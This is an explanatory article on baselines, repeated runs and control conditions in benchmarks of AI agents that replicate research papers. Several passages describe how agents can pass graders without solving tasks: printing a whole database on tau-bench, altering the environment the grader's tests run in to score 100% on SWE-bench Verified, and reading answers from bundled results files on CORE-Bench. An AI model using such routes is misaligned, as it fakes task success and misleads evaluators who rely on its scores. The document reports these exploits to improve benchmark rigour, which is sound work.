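# Baselines and run-to-run variance in evaluations of AI agents that replicate research

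## How an agent benchmark turns runs into a score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line and a file editor, so it can carry out tasks that take many steps. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the result. In one family of benchmarks, agents receive a published scientific paper and must replicate its findings. The scores serve as evidence of how much research AI systems can do without people.

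An agent's score means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as the score of an older agent or a human expert. The same agent also often scores differently when given the same task twice, so a gap between two agents may be partly due to chance. Even so, many published scores are based on one attempt per task.

### One task, from prompt to number

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science with released working code. At the hardest of three levels, the agent receives the code, the data and a file of instructions, and is prompted for particular results, such as a neural network's accuracy at a given point in its training. The agent has to install the code's dependencies, work out which command to run, run it, find the requested number in the output and write it into a report file.

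The model works through a surrounding program called the harness, or scaffold in many papers, which supplies its tools, feeds it the output of each command and determines when the run ends. Siegel and colleagues used a general-purpose harness called AutoGPT and a version of it that they had adapted to the benchmark. The term "evaluation harness" usually means something different. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing and operating such agents, uses it for the machinery that sets up each task, launches the agent and computes the score.

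Each CORE-Bench task starts on a fresh virtual machine, so nothing the agent did in one task carries over to the next. The agent has two hours and may spend up to $4 in model fees. A simple program then grades its report file. Siegel and colleagues had reproduced every paper by hand three times, and the program accepts a number that falls within the range those three results predict for a further reproduction. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that change when the code is rerun, so if the score varies between attempts, the cause is nearly always the agent.

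An agent can work on a task for up to two hours, and it scores 1 if every answer is right and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average across tasks. The test set has 45 papers, so solving one more or one fewer task at any level changes that level's score by 2.2 percentage points.

The score therefore applies to a whole configuration. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes an agent run as a combination of model, harness, software environment, stopping rule and grader. A score reported with only the model's name omits the other four.

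### Runs, averages and errors

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a run as "one draw." A benchmark run is one attempt at every task, and a score computed from one run per task is a single-pass score. An agent that attempts 500 tasks once each has completed 500 runs but one benchmark run, so its score is still a single-pass score.

A single-pass score estimates pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. (Pass@k and pass^k concern several attempts at the same task.) If an agent solves one task 60% of the time and another task never, its pass@1 over the two is 30%, but a single pass can only score 0% or 50%. With more tasks, the possible scores are closer together and some, but not all, of the luck averages out.

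Suppose a team runs a benchmark five times with an unchanged agent and gets scores of 22, 16, 20, 24 and 18%. The scores differ from their average of 20% by 2, −4, 0, 4 and −2 points, and the squares of those differences add up to 40. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 10, and the square root of 10 is about 3.2. This is the standard deviation, which describes how far a single run typically lands from the average. The standard error is the expected size of the sampling error in the average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 3.2 / √5, or about 1.4 points.

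More runs would leave the standard deviation roughly the same but shrink the standard error, which takes four times as many runs to halve. If the team had stopped after one benchmark run, it might have published 16% or 24%, and the result alone would not have shown whether the score was high or low by chance. A rival scoring 20% would have looked better if the published score was 16% and worse if it was 24%.

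The 1.4 points measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. A different set of tasks would have given a different average, and the error bar for that requires a separate calculation. Readers can interpret an error bar only if its caption states what varied. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extract knowledge about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, calculates its error bars by resampling the genes and cautions against reading them as the spread of repeated runs.

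### Three kinds of replication task

To "replicate" a paper can mean at least three different jobs. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, separate them using a framework by Dreber and Johannesson. An agent may re-run the authors' code on the authors' data. It may have to write its own code from the paper's description and apply it to the same data. Or it may test the paper's claim on new data. (The framework also includes checking whether a result survives other reasonable choices of analysis.)

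Failure means something different in each job. An agent that cannot re-run working code has usually failed to install the required software. An agent that cannot re-implement a method may have misread the paper, or the paper may have left out a step. When an agent tests a claim on new data, finding that the claim does not hold can be the correct answer.

The benchmarks that matter most for what follows divide up like this:

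- In CORE-Bench, agents re-run released code.
- In PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), agents re-implement 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with the authors' code off limits, and earn a replication score: the weighted share of a paper's rubric requirements that a submission meets.
- In ReplicationBench, by Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025), agents re-implement analyses from 20 astrophysics papers, in 111 tasks that range from counting the stars in a catalogue that satisfy four criteria (the answer is 864,268) to rebuilding a gravity simulation's force solver.
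- In ReplicatorBench, by Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026), agents test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. Human teams had found that 20 of the claims met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not.

The benchmark *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) spans the first two jobs. It took 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and grouped them by what their authors had released. The strongest of four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the papers with code, data and trained model all available, 27% of those without the trained model, and 12% of those without code. The drop from 41% to 12% is 2.7 times its standard error, above the conventional threshold of about two. The drop from 41% to 27% is only 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The three groups contain different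 papers, so some of the decline may come from differences between the papers rather than from the missing code.

Researchers don't use "reproduce" and "replicate" consistently. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some fields use the two words interchangeably, while others distinguish them in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, swapped its two definitions in 2020, according to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). Papers on AI agents are also inconsistent. Starace and colleagues use "replicate" for an agent's re-implementation of a paper and "reproduce" for running the finished submission on a clean machine. Kohler and colleagues call re-implementation "reproduction". Nguyen and colleagues reserve "replication" for new data, so they classify PaperBench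 under reproducibility. A benchmark's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents. It is safer to look at what the agent receives: the code, only the paper and its data, or a claim to test on data from elsewhere.

### What a run costs, and why laboratories care

These tasks are long and often require paying for rented graphics processors as well as model fees. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper by OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading by a second language model added $66 per paper, while human experts had needed tens of hours to grade each submission. At those rates, running the benchmark on a single agent costs about $9,300 once and about $28,000 three times.

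Salunkhe and colleagues reduced the average cost to $12.21 per run, before grading, by choosing the smallest experiment that would support each paper's central claim and running mostly open-weight models on their own cluster. Even with one attempt per agent at each paper, the 400 runs for four agents and 100 papers cost $4,835. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Time is easier to reduce. Siegel and colleagues calculated that their 270 tasks could take more than 20 days in sequence, but little more than two hours on hundreds of parallel machines. Parallel machines do not reduce model fees, however, and the team could afford only one benchmark run of their AutoGPT baseline, compared with three of their own agent.

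Large AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. Starace and colleagues offered PaperBench as a measure for three of them: OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework and the 2024 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They worry that a system able to replicate machine-learning research, and then improve on it, could speed up AI development faster than people can assess the risks. The same ability could also speed up safety research. Salunkhe and colleagues describe reproduction as a capability on which recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, would depend. If a laboratory tied a precaution to a threshold score, a single-pass result a point or two from the threshold would be weak grounds for deciding either way.

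### What papers publish about their runs

Readers mostly see the headline score, the average that a developer uses to announce or rank a system. Few papers report how far off it might be. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and an uncertainty estimate alone was enough to count. The review stops at 2024, leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so it does not show how common the practice is for agent benchmarks in particular.

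The evidence on agents is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *FlyAOC* lists five influential agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) whose papers give point estimates without confidence intervals or significance tests, and attributes the practice to expense. Newer papers often acknowledge this kind of limitation themselves. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) has no error bars on its main results because additional runs would have cost too much in model fees. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses one long run for each pairing of agent and task in its main experiments. It repeats six of the benchmarks four times to estimate the spread, and advises against treating the results as a leaderboard. Salunkhe and colleagues likewise decline to rank agents whose scores are close. This caution is reasonable for single-run data, provided that people who later quote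 the scores include the caveat.

Benchmark reports can lack a full description of the run as well as error bars. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix. The reports had used different harnesses, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none identified its software environment precisely enough for others to be sure they had loaded the same one.

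In this pilot, one auditor made a single pass, working from the abstract and code repository for two of the agent papers. Most of the gap between the agent papers and the older tests comes from the cost item and from vague statements of which benchmark version and subset the researchers used. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness item, which does not apply to the older tests, pulls the agent average down, but removing it from their table lowers that average slightly, to about 0.36.

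Unless a benchmark records cost and tools, a reader cannot tell whether an agent scored higher because it is better or because it had more attempts or better tools. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent can gain accuracy by calling its model several times and taking a majority vote. Few of the benchmark suites they surveyed record cost, and they knew of none that accounted for differences in the tools agents use.

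## What makes a baseline a control condition

Medical researchers face the same problem. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it, so a trial needs a second group of patients who resemble the first in everything except the drug. In 2000 the International Conference on Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules across the European Union, Japan and the United States, endorsed ICH E10, a guideline on choosing that group. The US Food and Drug Administration published its edition as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

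According to the FDA, the main purpose of a control group is to separate the effects of the treatment from those of other factors, such as the natural course of the disease or the patients' expectations. A baseline can do this for an AI agent if it meets conditions similar to those a control group must meet.

### The argument

The arms of an experiment are the configurations it compares. A control condition is an arm that matches the tested arm in everything except the factor under study. The case for holding baselines to this standard has three premises:

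1. A score depends on the model, the harness, the budget, the tasks, the grader and chance.
2. A difference between two arms shows the effect of one of these only if the others are equal.
3. Researchers can make the other factors equal directly, but chance is equal only on average, so both arms need repeated runs.

If the premises hold, a baseline with a different harness or a smaller budget cannot show why a new agent scored higher. A baseline run only once cannot show this either, unless the gap in scores is much larger than chance could produce.

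There is good evidence that the listed factors affect scores. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing only the harness moved pass rates by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Budget can matter far more. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from near zero with one attempt per problem to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten chosen answers was right.

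The prompt matters too, and researchers easily overlook it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, a system that searches for good computer programs, on packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with its default prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a bare description of the problem. With so few runs, a split at least this uneven would occur 40% of the time even if the prompt made no difference.

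Comparisons can be unfair even when every method gets the same settings. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to two simpler search methods, the best totals those methods found fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that the prompt's hints correct mistakes specific to ShinkaEvolve. The FDA warns of a similar problem in drug trials, where a drug can look inferior because the dose was too low. It also warns against filling a trial with patients for whom the older drug has already failed, because this favours the new drug. A benchmark built from tasks that an older agent failed favours newer agents in the same way.

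Two agents can attempt exactly the same tasks from the same starting state, which makes them easier to compare than two groups of patients. Patient groups are never identical, so clinical trials assign patients at random and rely on the differences averaging out. Running both agents over the same period also helps, because a company may update the model behind an online service without announcing it.

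### Why both arms need repeats

The agent in the earlier example had benchmark runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If a rival agent has the same true score and the same spread, and the team runs each agent once, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.2, or about 4.5 points. Averaging five benchmark runs of each agent reduces this to 2.0 points.

When researchers repeat their own agent but run the baseline only once, as Siegel and colleagues had to do with AutoGPT on CORE-Bench, luck in the single baseline run limits how precisely they can measure the gap between the two. With five agent runs and one baseline run, the standard deviation of the gap is 3.5 points, and more agent runs can't bring it below 3.2.

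Some developers now choose the number of repeats to reach a stated precision. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a model for speech and text, uses τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The paper reports running the 50 airline tasks 16 times each and the 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks eight times each, to keep the standard error within 1.5 points.

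### Types of baseline

The FDA guideline divides control groups into five types. Patients in the first four receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the test drug, or another active drug. The fifth type is the external control, a group of patients from outside the trial, often treated years earlier. Most baselines for agents closely resemble one of these types.

| Baseline | Nearest clinical equivalent | What it can show | What it leaves open |
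|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | No treatment | How many points the grader gives for no work | Whether a working agent earned its points through skill |
| The starting code, unchanged | The patient's condition before treatment | How much the agent improved what it received | Whether a much simpler agent would have done as well |
| A simple agent with the same model and budget | Active comparator | Whether the more complex design improves the score | Whether either agent is good enough to be useful |
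| An earlier system, run again alongside the new one | Active comparator | Whether the new system is better under the same conditions | Which of several changes made the difference |
| Numbers copied from an old paper | External or historical control | Whether a result is roughly in line with earlier work | Whether the agent or the test conditions caused the gap |

The simple agent also serves partly as a placebo. It makes about as many model calls as the complex agent but lacks the mechanism being tested, so any benefit from extra attempts alone appears in both arms. Running one agent at several budgets is like testing several doses of a drug.

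In medicine, "baseline" usually means a patient's condition before treatment. The FDA regards a trial that only compares patients before and after treatment as uncontrolled, or at best externally controlled, because patients can improve by themselves. Code does not improve by itself, so comparing an agent's final code with the starting code is safer. But if the code's result depends on chance, for instance because it trains a neural network from a random starting point, an agent can rerun the same code until it gets a good result, which will look like an improvement.

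Copied numbers are the weakest kind of control, and the FDA considers external controls usable only in unusual circumstances. For example, the official τ²-bench code deletes a model's earlier reasoning at each turn of the conversation. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* keeps the reasoning produced since the customer's latest message, and reports that the official setting consistently lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. Comparing the paper's τ²-bench results with numbers from the official code therefore compares settings as well as models.

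Gideoni and colleagues avoided a similar problem on a set of optimisation puzzles. Their computers differed from those used for the published ShinkaEvolve results, so they reran every method on identical machines and advised against comparing their scores with the published ones.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does nothing should score zero, but it scores above zero on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the grader mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, so the right final state for them is the original one.

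Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. In a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader looks for text from the database, so an agent can pass by printing the entire database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%.

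An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the benchmark, which changes how other results on it should be interpreted. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) has results for 14 models run with the same harness on 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30%, o3 scored 20% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%, all below the do-nothing agent.

These models may still be more useful than an agent that does nothing. A working agent can fail an impossible request by making a change it should have refused, yet complete real bookings that an idle agent would miss. For the same reason, subtracting 38 points from every score would not correct the results. The do-nothing score does give a minimum for how many of an agent's successes required action. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks, and doing nothing passes 19, so its minimum is eight. For GPT-5, which passed 15, the minimum is zero.

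This control costs almost nothing because it needs no model calls, but it does not catch every fault in a grader. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter, then treated the output as valid.

Replication benchmarks need their own versions of the idle agent. An agent that writes no report file scores zero on CORE-Bench, but one that answers "yes" to every claim in ReplicatorBench would get 51% of the verdicts right without opening a dataset, because 20 of the 39 claims had replicated.

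### Simple agents with the same budget

In 2023 and 2024, many researchers built coding agents with elaborate designs and credited those designs for their agents' high scores. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024, first version) compared three of these agents with much simpler ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The three were LDB, which steps through a program as it runs to find the bug; LATS, which explores a tree of alternative solutions; and Reflexion, which writes notes on why its last attempt failed.

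One of the simple agents, "retry", asks the model for a solution up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests in the problem description. Another, "warming", does the same but raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, in later attempts. Separate tests determine the final score. The researchers ran every agent five times. The results with GPT-4 were:

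| Agent | Mean accuracy | Range over five runs | Mean cost per benchmark run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDB | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
| Warming | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LATS | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |

The warming baseline matched the best complex agent at less than half the cost and outperformed LATS at about a fiftieth of LATS's cost. LDB beat plain GPT-4 by nearly four points, but repeated attempts produced almost the same gain. Without the simple agents, LDB's lead would have looked like evidence for its debugging method. The ranges also show why each agent should be run on the benchmark more than once, since a single run could have put LATS two points above GPT-4's average or seven points below it.

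The retry method depends on the example tests, because the agent stops once an attempt passes them. Replication tasks rarely include anything similar. An agent on CORE-Bench cannot check whether the number it found is correct, so a simple baseline there would need another way to choose among attempts, such as taking the most common answer.

### Code evolution

Gideoni and colleagues extend this test to harder problems. Code-evolution systems have a language model write programs, then score the programs and return some to the model to improve. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to find new mathematical results. These systems have many parts, such as multiple language models and rules for choosing which programs to develop further. Before this study, few researchers had compared them with simple methods.

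Gideoni and colleagues built two baselines. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a few that ran without errors, chosen at random, and asks for another batch. Neither favours high-scoring programs when deciding what to show the model. Each domain had its own limit on resources:

| Domain | Limit | Complex system | Random sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
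|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 in model fees per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 problems |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one graphics processor | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimisation puzzles | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Design of agent harnesses | About 50 to 90 harness evaluations | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

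The comparison was reasonably fair to the complex systems. ShinkaEvolve's lead author helped with the runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive. The comparison's main weakness is the small number of runs. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so luck could have decided some of those results.

Counting wins also gives weak evidence. If two methods were equally good and never tied, there would be an 11% chance that one of them won at least eight out of ten problems. The numbers support the title's claim that simple baselines are competitive, but do not establish that the baselines are better.

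Changing the problem had a clearer effect than changing the search method. For one inequality, where lower numbers are better, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521, matching AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. That improvement came from people, but if only one system had used the new formulation, the improvement would have seemed to come from that system.

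### How noise picked the wrong harness

The harness experiment shows what happens when researchers neglect repeats. Each search method designed harnesses for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to use in answering questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Following earlier work, Gideoni and colleagues scored each harness three times on the 2024 questions, kept the highest-scoring one, and tested it on the 2025 questions.

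Accuracy fell by more than ten points for every search method. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a simple harness that asked the model each question five or ten times and took the most common answer lost only about five points. It also beat every harness the searches had found. When the researchers rescored the chosen harnesses on the 2024 questions, ten times instead of three, the harnesses were less accurate than the searches had recorded.

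The searches had largely been selecting lucky scores. If 50 harnesses are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be almost 7 points too high on average, even though its harness is no better than the rest.

More repeats reduce the problem, but bringing the standard deviation down to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, over 20 times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a cascade that scores every harness cheaply, then scores the top fifth again with more repeats. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every harness thoroughly.

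They also suggest choosing the harness with the highest "probability of dominance", the chance that it would score highest if each candidate ran once. That harness may not have the highest average. For example, if one harness always scores 20% and another scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise, the first would win 90% of the time, but the second has the higher average, 20.8%. The right choice depends on whether users care more about reliability or about total successes.

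With both changes, random sampling found a harness that outperformed those from the earlier searches and did about as well as a ten-answer majority vote.

### Simple baselines for 36 published studies

AI agents can also build the baselines. For *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each presented a new deep-learning method for a problem in the physical or life sciences. They gave Claude Opus 5 the data and asked for a reasonable baseline. Its program could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models.

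They measured how much of the published method's advantage the baseline recovered:

baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

The trivial score is the score of a fixed rule, such as always predicting the average, and is used as the score of the do-nothing agent. In one task, which was to predict which mutations change a gene's activity, the trivial score was 0.50 and the published score was 0.80. A baseline scoring 0.77 would have a strength of 0.9.

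With five attempts at each task, the median strength across tasks was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the median attempt equalled or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Repeated attempts usually agreed, but on seven tasks their strengths differed by more than 0.2.

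The published scores are external controls, because Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the deep-learning methods. For some tasks, they also had to reconstruct how the original researchers had divided the data. The task documentation, which the agent was told to read, often gave the published score. The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a neural-network library. A strength near 1 is therefore a reason to rerun both methods under the same conditions, but does not by itself show that the published method adds nothing.

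### What complex systems still add

Some advantages remain after a fair comparison. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection even after accounting for computing costs. They also do not rule out that elaborate designs help on programming tasks harder than those in HumanEval.

In the machine-learning competitions, Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step to their baselines in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code, because programs it wrote in one go almost never ran. AIDE still beat random sampling in eight of the ten competitions, which suggests that building on earlier attempts helps with this kind of work. These competitions are also the domain closest to replicating a machine-learning paper.

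AlphaEvolve kept a large lead on one mathematical problem, fitting as many spheres as possible against a central sphere in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap cannot show how much its search method contributed.

Among the 36 published studies, the automatic baselines recovered less than half of the advantage on six tasks. All six used raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms. Deep learning may be most valuable where nobody has turned the data into tables, although the baselines did well on several other tasks with raw data.

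### When "no difference" means something

Many of these results take the form "the complex system did no better". This could be because the systems are equally good or because the test could not have shown a difference. The FDA guideline uses the term "assay sensitivity" for the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. Finding a difference demonstrates that a trial has this sensitivity, but a trial that finds none needs other evidence of it. The most direct evidence comes from adding a third arm that receives a treatment already known to work. If the trial cannot distinguish that treatment from a placebo, its result for the new drug is weak evidence.

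According to the FDA, a trial can lack sensitivity if its patients tend to recover by themselves, which leaves the drug no room to help. HumanEval had a similar weakness by 2024. GPT-4 alone solved 89.6% of the problems, so even a perfect agent could have gained only about ten points. The benchmark could still detect large differences, since GPT-3.5 alone scored 73.9% and LDB raised that to 80.2%. The results rule out a large advantage for LDB over warming with GPT-4, but not an advantage of a point or two.

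The nine-task experiments by Ellington and colleagues are a clear example of low sensitivity. When they gave the agent more time and more attempts, its average baseline strength rose from 0.88 to as much as 0.96, but no increase was statistically significant. With only nine tasks, this does not show that extra computing is useless. In a separate experiment on the same tasks, removing all the training data cut the median strength from 0.88 to 0.17, a significant drop, but removing 90% of the data cut it to 0.62, which was not significant. If nine tasks were too few to confirm the harm from losing 90% of the data, they could easily be too few to detect the benefit of a few more hours' work.

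The code-evolution study has better evidence of sensitivity in some domains than in others. In the machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE six times, while random sampling did so only twice, which suggests that the test can distinguish between search methods. On the mathematical problems, rewriting the inequality improved every method's result, so the scores respond to a better formulation of the problem, but it is less certain that they would respond to a better search method.

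Researchers can check a grader's sensitivity in the same way. Before using the official graders of several benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues tested them on work of known quality. For SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the correct fix, an empty fix, and the correct fix with one of its added lines removed. They kept only tasks whose graders passed a set of checks, including accepting the correct fix and giving the same verdicts three times in a row.

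*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) applies the idea to faulty tools, such as one that reports success without saving anything. When the researchers replayed the benchmarks' reference solutions, they saw no effect from the faults. The faults might have been harmless, or the solutions might never have triggered them. The researchers therefore wrote action sequences that did trigger the faults, and found that the faults could change the grader's verdict.

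### Does a safety threshold need a control?

One objection to this argument is that safety decisions concern a model's absolute level of capability. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model can replicate AI research does not need to know whether it outperforms another model, so the laboratory may seem to have no use for a control condition.

The objection is partly right. If an agent demonstrably replicates a difficult paper, the laboratory has learned that it can, and no comparison is necessary because the replication would not have happened without any work. The FDA makes a similar allowance for diseases whose course without treatment is predictable, where the known outcome can replace a control group. But the laboratory still has to know that its grader rewards only real successes. A threshold of 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks would have been meaningless, because an agent could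 pass it by doing nothing.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, and it matters more because it allows a laboratory to postpone precautions. Claiming that a model cannot yet do something is like claiming that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. The FDA says that a trial meant to support such a claim about a drug should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect, to show that the researchers would have noticed it.

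Agent benchmarks have produced misleadingly low scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section, lowering one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. Running a system known to be capable of the tasks would have revealed the fault, because that system would have failed them. A short time limit or an unsuitable harness can also hide an agent's ability.

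At the frontier, where there may be no AI system known to have the ability being tested, people can serve as the positive control, as in PaperBench's human baseline. Their success shows that the tasks are feasible and that the grader gives good work high scores. It doesn't show that the harness and budget were good enough for the model to show its ability, so a laboratory also needs to try stronger harnesses and larger budgets before it treats a low score as reassuring.

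## When the harness or the grader changes: CORE-Bench

In November 2025, the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest level of CORE-Bench, and reported a misleadingly low score of 42% (19 of 45 tasks). Within about a week, the same model's score rose to 78% and then to 95%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the team attributes the first rise to a different harness and the second to corrected grading.

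### From 42% to 95%

The first score was measured with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard harness. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, then sent the team a harness that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.5 solved 35 tasks with this harness. Because the prompts, the tools and the rules for managing the conversation all changed at once, it is unclear from the result which of them mattered.

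The team's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one benchmark run for each of these scores, so nobody had measured how much either would vary. But the variation has an upper limit, which it reaches when an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task. With 45 such tasks, the standard deviation of one benchmark run is √(45 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks, and the standard deviation of the gap between two runs is about 4.7 tasks. Even in this worst case, chance would produce a gap of 16 tasks only about once in a thousand comparisons. Real agents vary less, because they solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

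The rise from 78% to 95% cannot be run-to-run noise, because the agent did not run again. The team reread the answers it already had, accepted eight that the grading program had rejected, and dropped a task whose dataset was no longer online. That left two failures in 44 tasks. (The count is off by one: the agent had failed ten tasks, so these changes should have left one failure. Perhaps one of the nine tasks had already counted as solved.)

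The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so comparing its 95% with CORE-Agent's 42% mixes two grading standards. Even if the grading program had wrongly rejected CORE-Agent's answers on all eight tasks, correcting those grades would have raised CORE-Agent's score to at most 27 of 44, or 61%.

### What went wrong with the answer key

Siegel and colleagues used their three manual runs of each paper to calculate a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the next result 95% of the time. For three results, the standard formula is

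mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is their standard deviation. The interval therefore extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the three runs gave accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, the grader would accept anything from about 76% to 86%.

If all three results are identical, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. An agent could then fail because its answer differed in the last decimal place, a difference that computer arithmetic often produces. The method allowed for such differences only where the three results varied, and most of the benchmark's answers do not vary. Other rejected answers came from reasonable readings of vague questions.

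These faults mattered little when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later used a language model to search agents' logs for suspicious cases and checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading faults, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on a graph instead of the highest.

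Three repeats were also too few to show which answers vary. For one question, all three manual runs had agreed, but the grader kept failing agents that had made no visible mistake. Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer changed. If code gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three runs will agree about half the time. Another answer depended on whether the code ran under Python 3.6 or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Repeating the code in one software environment would not reveal that difference.

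Some faults made scores too high. In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything, usually by reading it from a results file that came with the code. In one, it could guess a label from a plotting library's default colour order. The December corrections could only raise the score, so 95% may overstate how often the agent reproduced a paper. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1.

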